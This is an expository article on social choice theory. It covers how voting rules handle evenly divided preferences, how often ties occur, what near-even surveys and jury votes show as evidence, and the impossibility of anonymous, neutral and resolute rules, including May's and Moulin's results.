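# Evenly Divided Preferences: How Voting Rules Treat Ties and When One Default Answer Is Justified

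## What it means for a group to be evenly divided

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' differing preferences into one collective result. Most of its well-known difficulties involve three or more options, but one of them, the tie, can arise with only two. Suppose that 100 people have to choose between A and B, and that 50 prefer A and 50 prefer B. A voting rule, meaning any fixed procedure that turns everyone's preferences into a result, can return A, B, or both as joint winners. Either single result looks arbitrary because A and B have equal support. Returning both is fair to each side but leaves the group without a choice.

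How much this matters depends on what the 100 people want and what the group needs the answer for. Some standard terms make both questions easier to discuss.

### Options, profiles and rules

An option is one of the answers the group could choose, here A or B. Voting theorists usually say "alternative", or "candidate" when the options are people. Options can be many kinds of things. *Introduction to the Theory of Voting* (Zwicker, 2016) gives the examples of candidates for mayor and different amounts to spend on a new firehouse.

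A profile lists everyone's preferences. In a group of 100, for example, person 1 might prefer A, person 2 might prefer B, and so on. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, describes a profile as the group's "public opinion" about the options. Miller also separates strong orderings, in which a person ranks every option strictly above or below every other, from weak orderings, which allow indifference. If all 100 people have strict preferences between A and B, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible profiles.

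The margin of A over B is the number of people who prefer A to B minus the number who prefer B to A. In the 50–50 group, the margin is 0. If one person switches from B to A, the margin becomes 2, because B loses a supporter and A gains one.

Fishburn (1973) treats a voting rule as a function that assigns to each profile a nonempty subset of the options, so a rule always returns at least one winner and may return several. An exact tie is a profile for which a rule returns two or more winners. Simple majority rule returns the option that more people prefer, or both options when equal numbers prefer each, so the 50–50 profile is an exact tie under this rule.

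Other rules produce ties at different splits of opinion. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, defines quota rules, under which an option wins if enough people support it. If the quota is 67 and the group splits 60–40, neither option reaches it and the rule returns both. Indifferent voters can have a similar effect. If 45 people prefer A, 40 prefer B and 15 are indifferent, simple majority rule picks A, but a rule that requires support from more than half of all 100 voters produces no single winner. Whether there is a tie therefore depends on both the profile and the rule.

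A resolute rule returns exactly one option on every profile, and an irresolute rule sometimes returns more. Simple majority rule is irresolute because it returns both options when the vote splits 50–50. "Always choose A" and "choose whatever person 1 prefers" are both resolute, but they are poor rules, and three standard requirements, or axioms, explain why.

Anonymity requires that the result stay the same when voters swap ballots. If person 1, who prefers A, trades ballots with person 2, who prefers B, the group is still split 50–50, and an anonymous rule must give the same result. The rule "choose whatever person 1 prefers" is not anonymous, because the trade changes its result from A to B.

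Neutrality requires a voting rule to treat the options equally, so if the options are relabelled, the result must be relabelled in the same way. If a neutral rule picks A when 60 people prefer A and 40 prefer B, it must pick B when 60 prefer B and 40 prefer A. The rule "always choose A" is not neutral because it picks A in both cases.

Pareto efficiency requires that the rule never pick an option when everyone prefers some other one. "Always choose A" violates this too, since it picks A even when all 100 people prefer B. The requirement excludes neither option in the 50–50 group, or even in a 99–1 group, because at least one person prefers each option. If the group added an option C that all 100 people rank below A, a Pareto-efficient rule could not choose C.

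Grossi presents axioms as a way to handle a very large space of possible rules. This group has 2¹⁰⁰ profiles with three possible results on each, so there are 3 raised to the power 2¹⁰⁰ different rules. An anonymous rule depends only on the count, and there are 101 possible counts, from 0–100 to 100–0, so requiring anonymity reduces the number of rules to 3¹⁰¹. That is vastly smaller, but still far too many to inspect one by one. Grossi adds that no axiom is beyond question.

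Xia (2022), in *Most Equitable Voting Rules*, reports that the literature widely regards anonymity and neutrality as "minimal demands", and points out that they are easy to meet if ties are acceptable. A rule that returns every option on every profile satisfies both, but is useless. For 100 people and two options, however, no rule can be anonymous, neutral and resolute.

### Four situations that people call "divided"

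A group is divided on a particular question, and the same 100 people may split 50–50 between A and B but 90–10 on the next item. Miller notes that "the majority" and "the minority" are unique, identifiable groups only when there is a single issue with exactly two sides. Even on a single question, "evenly divided" can describe quite different states of opinion.

A group of 100 people choosing between A and B can be evenly divided in different ways. One is indifference, in which nobody minds which option the group chooses. Another is an opposed split, in which 50 people strictly prefer A and 50 strictly prefer B. These cases are very different for the people concerned, but simple majority rule treats them identically. The notation of the mathematician Kenneth May, which Hansen (2009) sets out in *Kenneth O. May*, shows why. Each person gets the value 1 for preferring the first option, −1 for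 preferring the second and 0 for indifference, and the rule compares the number of 1s with the number of −1s. The group's value is 0 in both cases, because the rule compares 50 with 50 in the opposed split and 0 with 0 under universal indifference. In May's notation, that 0 means "the group is indifferent", even when none of its members is.

A tally that listed indifferent people separately would distinguish a divided group from an indifferent one. Many ballots and surveys do not allow that answer, so indifferent people who must respond pick an option anyway. In a trade article on taste tests, the market researcher Mark Moody gives an example in which 250 people taste two versions of an oatmeal and 55% prefer version A. The producer might conclude that the market contains two segments with different tastes. It is equally possible that most tasters cannot tell the two versions apart, so their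 answers are close to coin tosses and pull the totals toward 50–50. *Measuring Simple Preferences* (1985), a working paper on blind product tests, likewise attributes the choices of people who cannot tell the products apart to chance.

Moody's remedy is to give everyone the same pair a second time. In the example, 40 people switch from A to B and 40 switch from B to A. If guessers repeat their first choice by chance as often as they switch, 80 switchers imply about 160 guessers, or 64% of the sample. That leaves 90 people with a real preference, 57 for A and 33 for B. Moody concedes that doubling the number of switchers may overestimate the number of guessers, because a taster with no real preference may deliberately pick the other product the second time to balance their answers.

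In the group of 100, fifty firm supporters of each option would produce no switches on this test, while 100 people choosing at random would produce about 50. The test would still miss some indifferent people, such as those who always name the option that comes first. Asking people directly whether they have a preference is simpler, provided the analyst keeps "no preference" as a separate answer. An article in the trade magazine Quirk's says researchers commonly split those responses evenly between the two products. If 10 people prefer A, 10 prefer B and 80 do not care, researchers who do this would report a 50–50 split.

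With more than two options, strict preferences can also cancel out in more than one way. In *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections*, Faliszewski, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2023) start from a common measure of agreement, which is the absolute difference between the share of voters who prefer one option and the share who prefer the other, averaged over all pairs of options. A 50–50 split on two options scores 0, and a 51–49 split scores 0.02. With many options, an election scores 0 if half the voters hold one ranking and half hold its exact reverse, but also if every possible ranking is equally common. They call the first election polarized and the second diverse.

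Their polarization index distinguishes opposed camps from an even spread of rankings by measuring how much better two rankings represent the voters than one does. The distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of options that they put in a different order. If three of six voters rank three options A, B, C and the other three rank them C, B, A, the best single ranking has a total distance of 9 from the voters. The best two rankings have a total distance of 0, counting each voter's distance to the nearer one. If the six voters instead hold the six different possible rankings, the total is again 9 for the best single ranking, but 4 for the best two. The index is twice the reduction in total distance, divided by the number of voters times the number of pairs of options. This gives 2 × 9 / 18 = 1 for the opposed camps and 2 × 5 / 18, about 0.56, for the even spread. With eight options,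 the even spread scores only 0.232.

The later paper *Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections* (Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to ballots on which voters approve or disapprove each option. It compares 60 voters in two camps, each approving its own half of 60 candidates, with 60 voters who in effect toss a coin over every candidate and so are close to the indifferent group. One of the paper's agreement measures is near zero for both, at 0.00 and 0.10, while three polarization measures give the two camps 1.00 and the coin-tossers between 0.05 and 0.18. The measures can separate the two groups only because each voter answered 60 questions. On a single vote between A and B, the only possible rankings are AB and BA, so no index computed from the tally can distinguish voters with real preferences from voters who guessed.

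A near-even split, say 51 for A and 49 for B, is a third situation. Simple majority rule has no difficulty with it. Miller describes deadlock under that rule as a "knife-edge" condition, which any one voter can remove by changing sides. At 51–49 the rule returns A, just as it does at 99–1. People may still object to the result because the losing side is only one person smaller than it would have been in a tie. If the 100 people are a sample from a larger population, it is also statistically uncertain whether A leads in that population.

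A cycle is a different kind of division, and it needs at least three options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* gives the smallest example, with three people who rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB. In a group of 100, 34 people might hold the first ranking, 33 the second and 33 the third. Then 67 people prefer A to B, 67 prefer B to C, and 66 prefer C to A. No pair of options is close to a 50–50 split, but the group is still divided in the sense that, whichever option it picks, about two thirds of its members would have preferred the same alternative.

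### What the group needs the answer for

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* frames its subject as the question of how a central authority should combine individual opinions to best reflect the "overall group opinion". That wording doesn't distinguish between three tasks that can require different answers when opinion is evenly divided: making a decision that binds everyone, setting a default that each person can change, and reporting what the group thinks.

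Suppose the 100 people live in a village that will build one firehouse, at site A or site B. The decision is binding, nobody can build their own firehouse instead, and half a building at each site would be useless. If all 100 would prefer either site to no firehouse, Pareto efficiency rules out failing to decide. The case for a single answer is about as strong here as it gets, but it doesn't favour A over B. It also depends on what happens if the village doesn't decide. If B were "build nothing", a deadlock would give B's supporters what they wanted.

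Now suppose 100 employees are split 50–50 on whether an office printer should use one side of the paper or both. They do not need to agree, because each can change the setting for their own documents. A default answer is the answer that takes effect when nobody makes another choice, and the opt-out cost is the effort or other burden of replacing it. If the opt-out cost were zero and everyone remembered to switch, 50 people would end up with each setting, whichever was the default. If the opt-out cost is c per person and everyone who dislikes the default switches, the total is 50c under either default. With a 51–49 split, the total is 49c under the more popular setting and 51c under the other, a difference hardly worth a dispute. If everyone is indifferent, the total is 0. The office may want a default so that the printer can work before anyone chooses a setting, but it could instead ask each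 new employee to choose.

A single answer is least justified when the task is to report what a group prefers. "Fifty prefer A and fifty prefer B" is a true and complete report of an evenly divided group. "The group prefers A" is false, and there is no practical need to say it. If the members are indifferent, the report should instead say that nobody minds which option is chosen.

Results are harder to report when the ballots express judgements about a fact rather than preferences, a distinction that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also draws, because readers may want to know which answer is probably correct. In Grossi's model, voters judge independently and each is right with the same probability p, greater than one half. A 50–50 vote is then equally likely whichever answer is true, so it gives no evidence for either. The vote multiplies the odds in favour of A by p/(1 − p) raised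 to the power of A's margin in votes. If p is 0.6, a 51–49 vote multiplies them by 1.5², or 2.25. That is some evidence for A, but much less than an announcement that A had won would suggest, and it is weaker still if the voters copied one another.

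## How often votes tie and what a near-even sample shows

### Exact ties between two options

How often a group's votes tie depends on its size and on how its members vote. In the simplest model, each of n voters independently chooses A or B with probability one half. All 2ⁿ profiles are then equally likely, so the chance of a tie is the share of profiles in which exactly half the voters prefer A. With four voters, 6 of the 16 profiles are ties, or 37.5%. With 100 voters, about 1.01 × 10²⁹ of the roughly 1.27 × 10³⁰ profiles are ties, or about 8%.

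For large groups, the chance of a tie is roughly √(2/(πn)). The number of tied profiles is n!/((n/2)!)², which Stirling's approximation, n! ≈ √(2πn)(n/e)ⁿ, simplifies to roughly 2ⁿ√(2/(πn)). Dividing by the 2ⁿ possible profiles gives the chance of a tie, which is about 8% for 100 voters, 0.8% for 10,000 and 0.08% for a million. A hundred times as many voters makes a tie only ten times rarer because the typical gap between the count for A and n/2 grows with √n, so the probability is spread over a range of counts that grows at the same rate.

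The formula holds for even n. An odd number of voters with strict preferences cannot tie, but close results are still common. If 101 voters each decide by coin toss, the chance of a one-vote margin is about 16%.

As the number of voters grows, ties become rarer much faster if opinion leans even slightly to one side. If each of n voters prefers A with probability p, the chance of a tie is approximately √(2/(πn)) multiplied by (4p(1 − p)) to the power n/2. At p = 0.51, 4p(1 − p) is 0.9996. With 100 voters, this lowers the chance of a tie only slightly, from 8.0% to 7.8%. With 10,000 voters, 0.9996 to the power 5,000 is about 0.135, so the chance falls from 0.8% to about 0.1%. With 100,000 voters, it is about 5 in a trillion.

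In practice nobody knows p in advance. If every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, all n + 1 possible counts are equally likely too, and the chance of a tie is 1/(n + 1), or about 1% for 100 voters and 0.01% for 10,000. For independent voters who share the same p, a tie is most likely when p = 1/2, as with a fair coin.

Voters who coordinate can tie far more often than any of these formulas imply. *How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?* (Xia, 2020) cites the US presidential election of 1800, in which Thomas Jefferson and Aaron Burr tied because each elector had two votes and all 73 electors from their party gave one to each man. The House of Representatives deadlocked 35 times before it chose Jefferson, and the Twelfth Amendment later changed the procedure.

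### Ties among three or more options

With more than two options, the chance of a tie also depends on the voting rule. Xia studies this mainly for large electorates. One of the models is impartial culture, the fair coin's counterpart for rankings, in which each voter independently draws one of the possible rankings with equal probability. In this model, the chance of a two-way tie again shrinks like 1/√n under most common rules, including plurality, which counts first places, Borda, which awards points by rank, and veto, under which each voter marks down one option. For these three rules, a tie among k options is either impossible with n voters or has a chance that shrinks like n to the power −(k − 1)/2, so the chance of a three-way tie, where one is possible, shrinks like 1/n.

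Xia points out that legislators sometimes overlook three-way ties. Alabama's 2019 code covers a tie between the top two candidates in a county election, but not a tie among the top three.

Copeland's rule, which gives an option a point for each rival it beats by a majority, is the exception among the rules. As the number of voters grows, the chance of some tie approaches a constant above zero. The scores are small whole numbers whose range depends on the number of options, so adding voters does not spread them out. If three options form a cycle, each beats one rival and loses to the other, so all three score one point whether there are 99 voters or 99 million. With four options, the scores can be 2, 2, 1 and 1, which is a two-way tie for first place even if none of the six pairwise contests was close.

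Xia acknowledges that few real electorates resemble impartial culture. The paper's more general model lets an adversary choose each voter's probability distribution from a permitted set, and the voters then draw their rankings independently. For the rules in the study, the chance of a k-way tie is then zero, shrinks exponentially with the number of voters n, or shrinks no faster than a power of n. For scoring rules such as Borda, the chance shrinks exponentially when no mixture of the permitted distributions leaves at least k options tied on average. The contrast between 50% and 51% support is the two-option case of this result.

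Xia also counted ties in 307 sets of complete rankings from PrefLib, an online library of preference data. Borda tied on 1.6% of them, Copeland on 2.6%, plurality on 4.6% and veto on 31.3%. Copeland tied much less often than the random model suggests, probably because real preferences have more structure than random ones. Veto tied so often mostly because many of the sets had more options than voters. Under veto, a tie is certain whenever the options outnumber the voters by two or more. For example, if five people each mark down one of eight options, at least three options are left unmarked and share first place. Xia warns against reading these percentages as estimates for presidential elections, and not every set of rankings comes from an election.

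One kind of structure that prevents ties under Copeland is a Condorcet winner, an option that a majority prefers to each other option head-to-head, because no other option can match its Copeland score. Boehmer and Schaar (2022), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, found one in most of the elections they built from sources such as sports rankings, music charts and indicators of city life. Borda's low rate of ties is probably due simply to its wide range of possible scores. With 30 voters and 15 options, an option's Borda score can range from 0 to 420, while its plurality count ranges only from 0 to 30.

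Ties are even more common when a group elects a committee, because two committees can tie even if they differ by only one member. *Ties in Multiwinner Approval Voting* (2023) simulated elections of five members from 30 candidates, in which voters could approve as many candidates as they liked. The chance of a tie ranged from about 5% to nearly 100%, depending on the rule and the number of voters. The rule that tied most often selects a committee that gives the most voters at least one member they approve of, and many committees can reach the same number of voters.

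### What a near-even sample can show

If all 100 members of a group vote, a 51–49 count is exact. A survey samples only part of a population, so the split among its respondents may differ by chance from the split in the whole population.

Suppose 1,000 people, drawn at random from a large population, divide 52–48 in favour of A. The standard error of A's share is √(0.52 × 0.48/1,000), or 1.58 percentage points, and the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, about 3.1 points. The survey is compatible with support for A between 48.9% and 55.1%. A's lead is 4 points, but the margin of error on the lead is 6.2 points, because every point that A loses goes to B. If the population were split exactly 50–50, about one sample in five would show a lead at least this large for either A or B.

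So the survey does not establish either that A leads or that the population is evenly divided. Even a 500–500 split in the sample would be consistent with a true share for A of 47% or 53%, and 53–47 is a clear win in a large electorate. Finding no lead is good evidence of an even division only if the sample was large enough to detect a lead of the size that matters.

Detecting the lead in a true 51–49 split takes a very large sample. A common standard is a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when opinion is exactly even and detects the real lead 80% of the time. Meeting it takes (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25/0.01², or about 19,600 people, where 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% requirements, 0.25 is the variance of a single answer when opinion is near even, and 0.01 is the distance from 50%. With 1,000 respondents, the same test would detect the lead only about one time in ten, and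 about a quarter of samples would put the less popular option ahead. Because the distance is squared, a 50.5–49.5 split requires four times as many people, about 78,400, while a 55–45 split requires fewer than 800.

These calculations assume that every member of the population is equally likely to be sampled and that every answer is accurate. When opinion is close to even, small departures from either assumption can change which option appears to lead.

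If a population is split exactly 50–50, but 11% of A's supporters answer a survey and only 10% of B's do, A gets 11/21 of the answers, or 52.4%. With 1,000 respondents, this looks like an ordinary near-even result, but with 20,000 the margin of error is 0.7 points, so the larger sample makes A's false lead look real.

Question wording can also make an even split look like a small majority. Suppose 48% firmly prefer site A, 48% firmly prefer site B, and the other 4% tend to agree with any proposal. "Should the village build at site A?" gets 52% yes, and so does "Should the village build at site B?" Asking half the respondents each version would reveal the problem, but asking more people the same version would not.

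Unstable answers usually pull the result towards the middle. If a population is truly 60–40 and each person has a 20% chance of giving the opposite of their real preference, the expected result is 56–44. At a 50% chance, the expected result is 50–50 whatever the real preferences are. A larger sample only makes the estimate of this shifted result more precise. Asking the same people twice, as Moody proposed for taste tests, gives some idea of how large the shift is.

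### Votes as evidence about a correct answer

When voters judge which of two answers is correct, rather than which they prefer, the classic result is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician. It assumes that voters are independent and that each is right with the same probability p, greater than one half. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1. If p is 0.6, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time.

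Those percentages apply before anyone has seen the count. In *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, List (2004) examines how much confidence a particular count justifies. Opposing votes cancel in pairs, so the odds that A is correct depend on the margin, not the size of the group. With p = 0.6, a 55–45 result multiplies those odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A 5,005–4,995 result does the same, although the winning share is only 50.05%. An exact tie leaves the odds unchanged, however many people voted.

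List compares a jury that votes 12–0 with one that votes 507–493. Under Condorcet's assumptions, the second verdict is more reliable because its margin is 14 votes, compared with 12 for the first.

The final odds also depend on how likely each answer was before the vote. If A and B started out equally likely, a margin of 10 makes A about 98% likely. If A had a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, the same margin makes it only about 5% likely. List calculates that reaching 99% from that starting point takes a margin of 29. This would require all the votes in a jury of 29, or at least 315 votes in a jury of 600, to be for A.

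However, if 10,000 independent voters were each right 60% of the time, about 6,000 of them should have chosen the correct answer. The 5,005–4,995 count is so improbable under that assumption, whichever answer is correct, that it is stronger evidence against the assumption than for A. Romeijn and Atkinson's *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence* shows that when the voters' reliability is unknown, the size of the group matters as well as the margin. For example, if every reliability between 50% and 100% is equally likely at the start, the 55–45 vote multiplies the odds for A by about 5, while the 5,005–4,995 vote multiplies them by only about 1.2. Such a close count in the larger group suggests that the voters are barely more reliable than coin flips.

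List identifies another assumption, that voters are equally reliable whichever answer is true. Suppose instead that they are right 70% of the time when A is correct and 60% of the time when B is. A group of 100 would then cast, on average, 70 votes for A if A is correct and 40 if B is. A 50–50 split is closer to the second figure, and is almost 800 times as likely if B is correct. So an exact tie is uninformative only if the two kinds of error are equally likely.

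Independence is probably the assumption that fails most often. If the 100 voters belong to 20 households of five, and each household votes as a bloc, a 55–45 result amounts to 11 households against 9. The margin falls from 10 to 2, so the odds rise by a factor of 2.25 instead of 58. Secret ballots do not solve this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never communicate can still make the same mistake because they share evidence or a way of thinking, or even because they are in the same uncomfortable room.

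In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) analyze votes in which everyone relies on a single body of evidence. If ten jurors acquit a defendant known to be guilty, the evidence was probably misleading, and the eleventh juror is likely to acquit too. Adding jurors reduces errors in interpreting the evidence but cannot correct the evidence itself, so the majority's reliability approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. If that probability is 90% whichever answer is true, even a unanimous vote of 10,000 people cannot raise the odds that an answer is correct by more than a factor of 9. If each voter has a 60% chance of reading the evidence correctly, a margin of 10 votes raises those odds by a factor of about 7.8.

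This arithmetic applies only if one of the answers is correct, which Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the approach's main metaphysical assumption. The village choosing between two firehouse sites might disagree about which site would let engines reach more homes within ten minutes. That question has a correct answer, and a 55–45 vote is some evidence about it. But the villagers might agree on the response times and disagree about whether faster response is worth more noise beside the school. Each vote may then accurately report what that person cares about. In that case, the formula has no value for p, and a larger group has no error to average out. Polling more villagers would give a better estimate of the split without making either site more likely to be "right".

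Some philosophers think that questions of value have correct answers, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as controversial. Anyone who applies a jury theorem on that basis still needs reason to think that people are right about values more often than wrong, and that their errors do not all come from the same upbringing or culture.

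## Why equal treatment and a guaranteed single winner conflict

If votes are not evidence about a correct answer, the voting rule needs some other justification. A common one is that the rule treats all voters alike and all options alike. With two options, these requirements come close to singling out simple majority rule. But a rule that meets them cannot name a winner when the two sides are equal.

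### Two arguments for majority rule

May's theorem, from 1952, covers rules for two options in which each voter prefers A, prefers B or is indifferent, and the rule returns A, B or a tie. May required the rule to give a result on every profile and to be anonymous, neutral and positively responsive. To be positively responsive, a rule that returns A or a tie must return A after one voter moves towards A and nobody else changes. The voter can move from B to indifference, from indifference to A, or from B to A. May proved that simple majority rule is the only rule that meets all four conditions.

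The proof starts from anonymity, which means the result can depend only on how many people prefer each option. If equal numbers prefer A and B, swapping the labels leaves the counts unchanged, so neutrality requires a result that the swap also leaves unchanged, and only a tie meets that requirement. For example, if 49 of 100 people prefer A, 49 prefer B and 2 are indifferent, the result must be a tie. If one of the indifferent people moves to A, positive responsiveness makes A the winner, and A still wins, 51–49, if the other follows. The same steps work for any lead, and neutrality gives the matching result for B.

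Anonymity and neutrality alone therefore produce the tie at 50–50, and positive responsiveness rules out ties at other counts. Without positive responsiveness, a rule with a quota of 67 votes would also qualify, even though it returns a tie at 60–40 and still returns one after another person switches to A. A rule that always returns both options would qualify too, as would one that picks the option with fewer supporters. But positive responsiveness is a strong requirement. If 99 villagers do not care where the firehouse goes and one prefers site A, site A must win. Anyone who thinks a group should act only on a substantial margin will reject this requirement.

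The political scientist Douglas Rae proposed a different argument for majority rule in 1969, and Michael Taylor, also a political scientist, proved it the same year. Someone who does not know which side they will be on might want the rule that most often gives them the result they voted for. In the simplest version, each voter independently favours A or B with equal probability. Majority rule then gives voters, on average, the best chance of being on the winning side. In any profile, the share of voters who get their way equals the share who support the chosen option, so choosing the more popular option every time gives the highest average.

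With three voters, two of the eight profiles are unanimous and six split 2–1, so under majority rule the chance of being on the winning side, averaged over voters, is 2/8 × 1 + 6/8 × 2/3, or 75%. If A needed all three votes and B won otherwise, the average would be 62.5%. A rule that always followed person 1 would satisfy that person every time but each of the others only half the time, for an average of 67%.

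The advantage of majority rule shrinks in larger groups. With 101 voters, the chance of being on the winning side is only about 54%. At an exact tie the advantage disappears, since half the voters get their way whichever option wins. Every tie-breaking method gives voters the same average chance of being on the winning side, so the Rae–Taylor result provides no reason to prefer one method to another.

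### The proof for two voters and two options

Suppose that voter 1 prefers A to B and voter 2 prefers B to A. A resolute rule must pick one option, so suppose it picks A. If the labels A and B are swapped, voter 1 prefers B to A and voter 2 prefers A to B, and by neutrality the rule must now pick B. But the same profile results if the two voters swap ballots instead, and by anonymity the rule must then still pick A. A resolute rule cannot pick both A and B for the same profile. If the rule picks B at the start, the same argument applies with the letters exchanged. So no rule for two voters and two options is anonymous, neutral and resolute.

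Xia observes that this result is so basic that it has no standard name, and calls it the "ANR impossibility", after anonymity, neutrality and resolvability (another word for resoluteness). The argument works for any even number of voters, with half in voter 1's position and half in voter 2's. It does not depend on how the rule picks a winner, so a more sophisticated formula cannot avoid the problem.

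An odd number of voters with strict preferences cannot tie under simple majority rule, so they can avoid this conflict. But if one member of a 101-person committee abstains, the other 100 can split 50–50.

### Three or more options

With more options, the answer depends on the number of voters, n, and the number of options, m. Suppose that every voter ranks all the options without ties. Hervé Moulin proved in 1983 that an anonymous, neutral and resolute rule exists exactly when m is not a sum of divisors of n that are each greater than 1. The same divisor may appear more than once in the sum.

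The condition comes from profiles with too much symmetry. A relabelling of the options is a symmetry of a profile if it leaves the tally of ballots unchanged. If a symmetry turns A into B, an anonymous and neutral rule cannot pick A, for the same reason as in the two-voter proof. So the rule can only pick an option that every symmetry leaves in place.

With six voters and five options, a rule that treats all voters and all options equally can be unable to pick a single winner. Since 5 = 2 + 3, and both 2 and 3 divide 6, the options can be split into a pair, A and B, and a trio, C, D and E. One relabelling swaps A with B and turns C into D, D into E and E into C. Applied repeatedly to the ranking ABCDE, it produces BADEC, ABECD, BACDE, ABDEC and BAECD, and then returns to ABCDE. If each of the six voters holds a different one of these rankings, the relabelling leaves the tally unchanged, so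 the rule would have to pick an option that the relabelling doesn't move, but it moves all five.

Conversely, if m is not such a sum, every profile has at least one option that the rule can pick. A relabelling that moves any option changes every complete ranking, so the symmetries of a profile sort its ballots into batches, each as large as the number of symmetries, counting the one that moves nothing. The number of symmetries therefore divides n. The symmetries also sort the options into groups whose members they turn into one another. By a standard result in group theory, the size of each group divides the number of symmetries, and so divides n. The group sizes add up to m, so they cannot all be greater than 1. Some option is therefore in a group by itself, and the rule can pick it because no symmetry moves it.

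The option that stays in place may be a terrible choice. Suppose two of four voters rank three options A, B, C and the other two rank them B, A, C. The divisors of 4 greater than 1 are 2 and 4, which cannot add up to 3, so an anonymous, neutral and resolute rule exists. But swapping A and B leaves the tally unchanged, so the rule cannot pick either of them and has to pick C, which all four voters rank last.

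If all four voters reverse their rankings, the swap is still a symmetry, so the rule must pick C again, even though C has moved from everyone's last choice to their first. Bubboloni and Gori (2016) discuss this defect as "reversal bias" in *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences*. The village has the same problem. With 100 villagers and two sites, no suitable rule exists. With a third option, to build nothing, one exists, but if the villagers split 50–50 between the sites and all rank "build nothing" last, the rule must choose "build nothing".

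Pareto efficiency rules out choosing an option that everyone ranks below some other option, and adding it makes the condition much stricter. Moulin's second result, as Bubboloni and Gori state it, is that an efficient, anonymous, neutral and resolute rule exists exactly when n shares no factor greater than 1 with m! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to m), so every divisor of n greater than 1 must also be greater than m. If some prime factor p of n is no larger than m, the voters can rotate p options through the top p places in equal numbers and all rank the remaining options below them. The only options that stay in place are ones that everyone ranks below the top p, and efficiency excludes those. If there is no such factor, no profile has a symmetry that moves any option, so the rule can pick an efficient one.

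The table gives the outcome for small groups. "None" means no anonymous, neutral and resolute rule exists. "Inefficient" means such rules exist, but each of them sometimes picks an option that everyone ranks below another. "Efficient" means at least one such rule is also Pareto efficient.

| Voters | 2 options | 3 options | 4 options | 5 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | Inefficient | None | Inefficient |
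| 3 | Efficient | None | Inefficient | Inefficient |
| 4 | None | Inefficient | None | Inefficient |
| 5 | Efficient | Efficient | Efficient | None |
| 6 | None | None | None | None |
| 7 | Efficient | Efficient | Efficient | Efficient |

No efficient rule can treat voters and options equally and always return a single winner when the number of voters is even. Such a rule exists for a group of 35 with up to four options, and for a group of 101, a prime number, with up to 100 options. It would be odd to choose the size of an electorate on this basis, and even when a suitable rule exists, the familiar rules may not qualify. Bubboloni and Gori show that Borda and Copeland always return a single winner only with two options and an odd number of voters. With five voters and three options, a suitable rule exists, but Borda and Copeland still need a tie-breaker on some profiles. Moulin's result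 guarantees only that a tie-breaker with the right properties exists.

Some groups need a ranking of all the options rather than a single winner. Xia reports that Bubboloni and Gori again found the condition to be that n and m! have no common factor greater than 1, this time without requiring efficiency. Any relabelling that moves an option changes every strict ranking, so a single symmetry rules out all of them. In the four-voter example, a rule could put C last without favouring anyone, but it could not put A above B or B above A.

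The numbers of voters and options rule out the conflict less often when voters do not rank every option. Suppose that seven people each name only their favourite of five options, and that A, B and C get one vote each while D and E get two each. Rotating A, B and C and swapping D and E moves every option but leaves the tally unchanged. The conflict would not arise if the seven voters ranked all five options. Xia proves that when people may rank as few options as they like, the impossibility holds for every sufficiently large electorate if there are five options, or seven or more.

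One of Xia's examples is New York City's 2021 Democratic mayoral primary, in which close to a million voters could each rank up to five of 13 candidates. If everyone had ranked just one, seven candidates could have tied on one total and the other six on another. Such a split is possible with any turnout of 30 or more.

Giving up a little anonymity can remove the conflict. Bubboloni and Gori also study rules that treat voters alike only within subcommittees, for example when a committee's president has a special role. If the president ranks every option, a symmetry must leave that ranking unchanged, so it cannot move any option. An efficient, neutral and resolute rule that treats all the other members alike therefore exists for any number of voters and options.

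### Keeping equal treatment wherever possible

A rule that cannot be anonymous and neutral on every profile can still be both on most profiles. Xia starts from an anonymous and neutral rule that allows ties, such as plurality, and considers its resolute refinements, which pick one of the tied winners on each profile. A profile is "problematic" if each tied winner is moved by some symmetry of the profile. On these profiles, every refinement violates anonymity or neutrality. A "most equitable" refinement satisfies both on all other profiles, and Xia proves that one always exists.

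We can build such a rule by sorting the profiles into classes, putting two profiles in the same class if we can turn one into the other by swapping ballots between voters, relabelling the options, or both. In each class, we pick one profile as the representative and choose a tied winner that no symmetry of that profile moves. For every other profile in the class, we relabel that winner in the same way as the profile. Several relabellings may turn the representative into a given profile, but they all produce the same winner because no symmetry moves the representative's winner.

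In one of Xia's examples, ten voters rank five options and all put E last, so the other four tie under veto. Swapping A and B leaves the tally of rankings unchanged, so neither can win if the two are treated equally. More voters rank C first and D second than the reverse, so C and D are not interchangeable, and a most equitable refinement can choose between them. In another example, only A and B tie and they are interchangeable, so no refinement can pick a single winner and treat them equally.

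This guarantee applies to each profile separately. Xia (2024) points out in *Computing Most Equitable Voting Rules* that no other rule is therefore more likely to satisfy both properties, whatever the probabilities of the different profiles. The rules in that paper also output whether the choice of winner satisfied both properties. If it didn't, no rule could have done so, which is useful for a losing side to know. If the number of options is fixed, the computation is manageable even for large electorates. Otherwise, for many kinds of ballot, the check is as hard as the graph isomorphism problem, which is to determine whether two networks are identical apart from the names of their points. The fastest known methods for that problem are slightly slower than the usual standard for an efficient algorithm.

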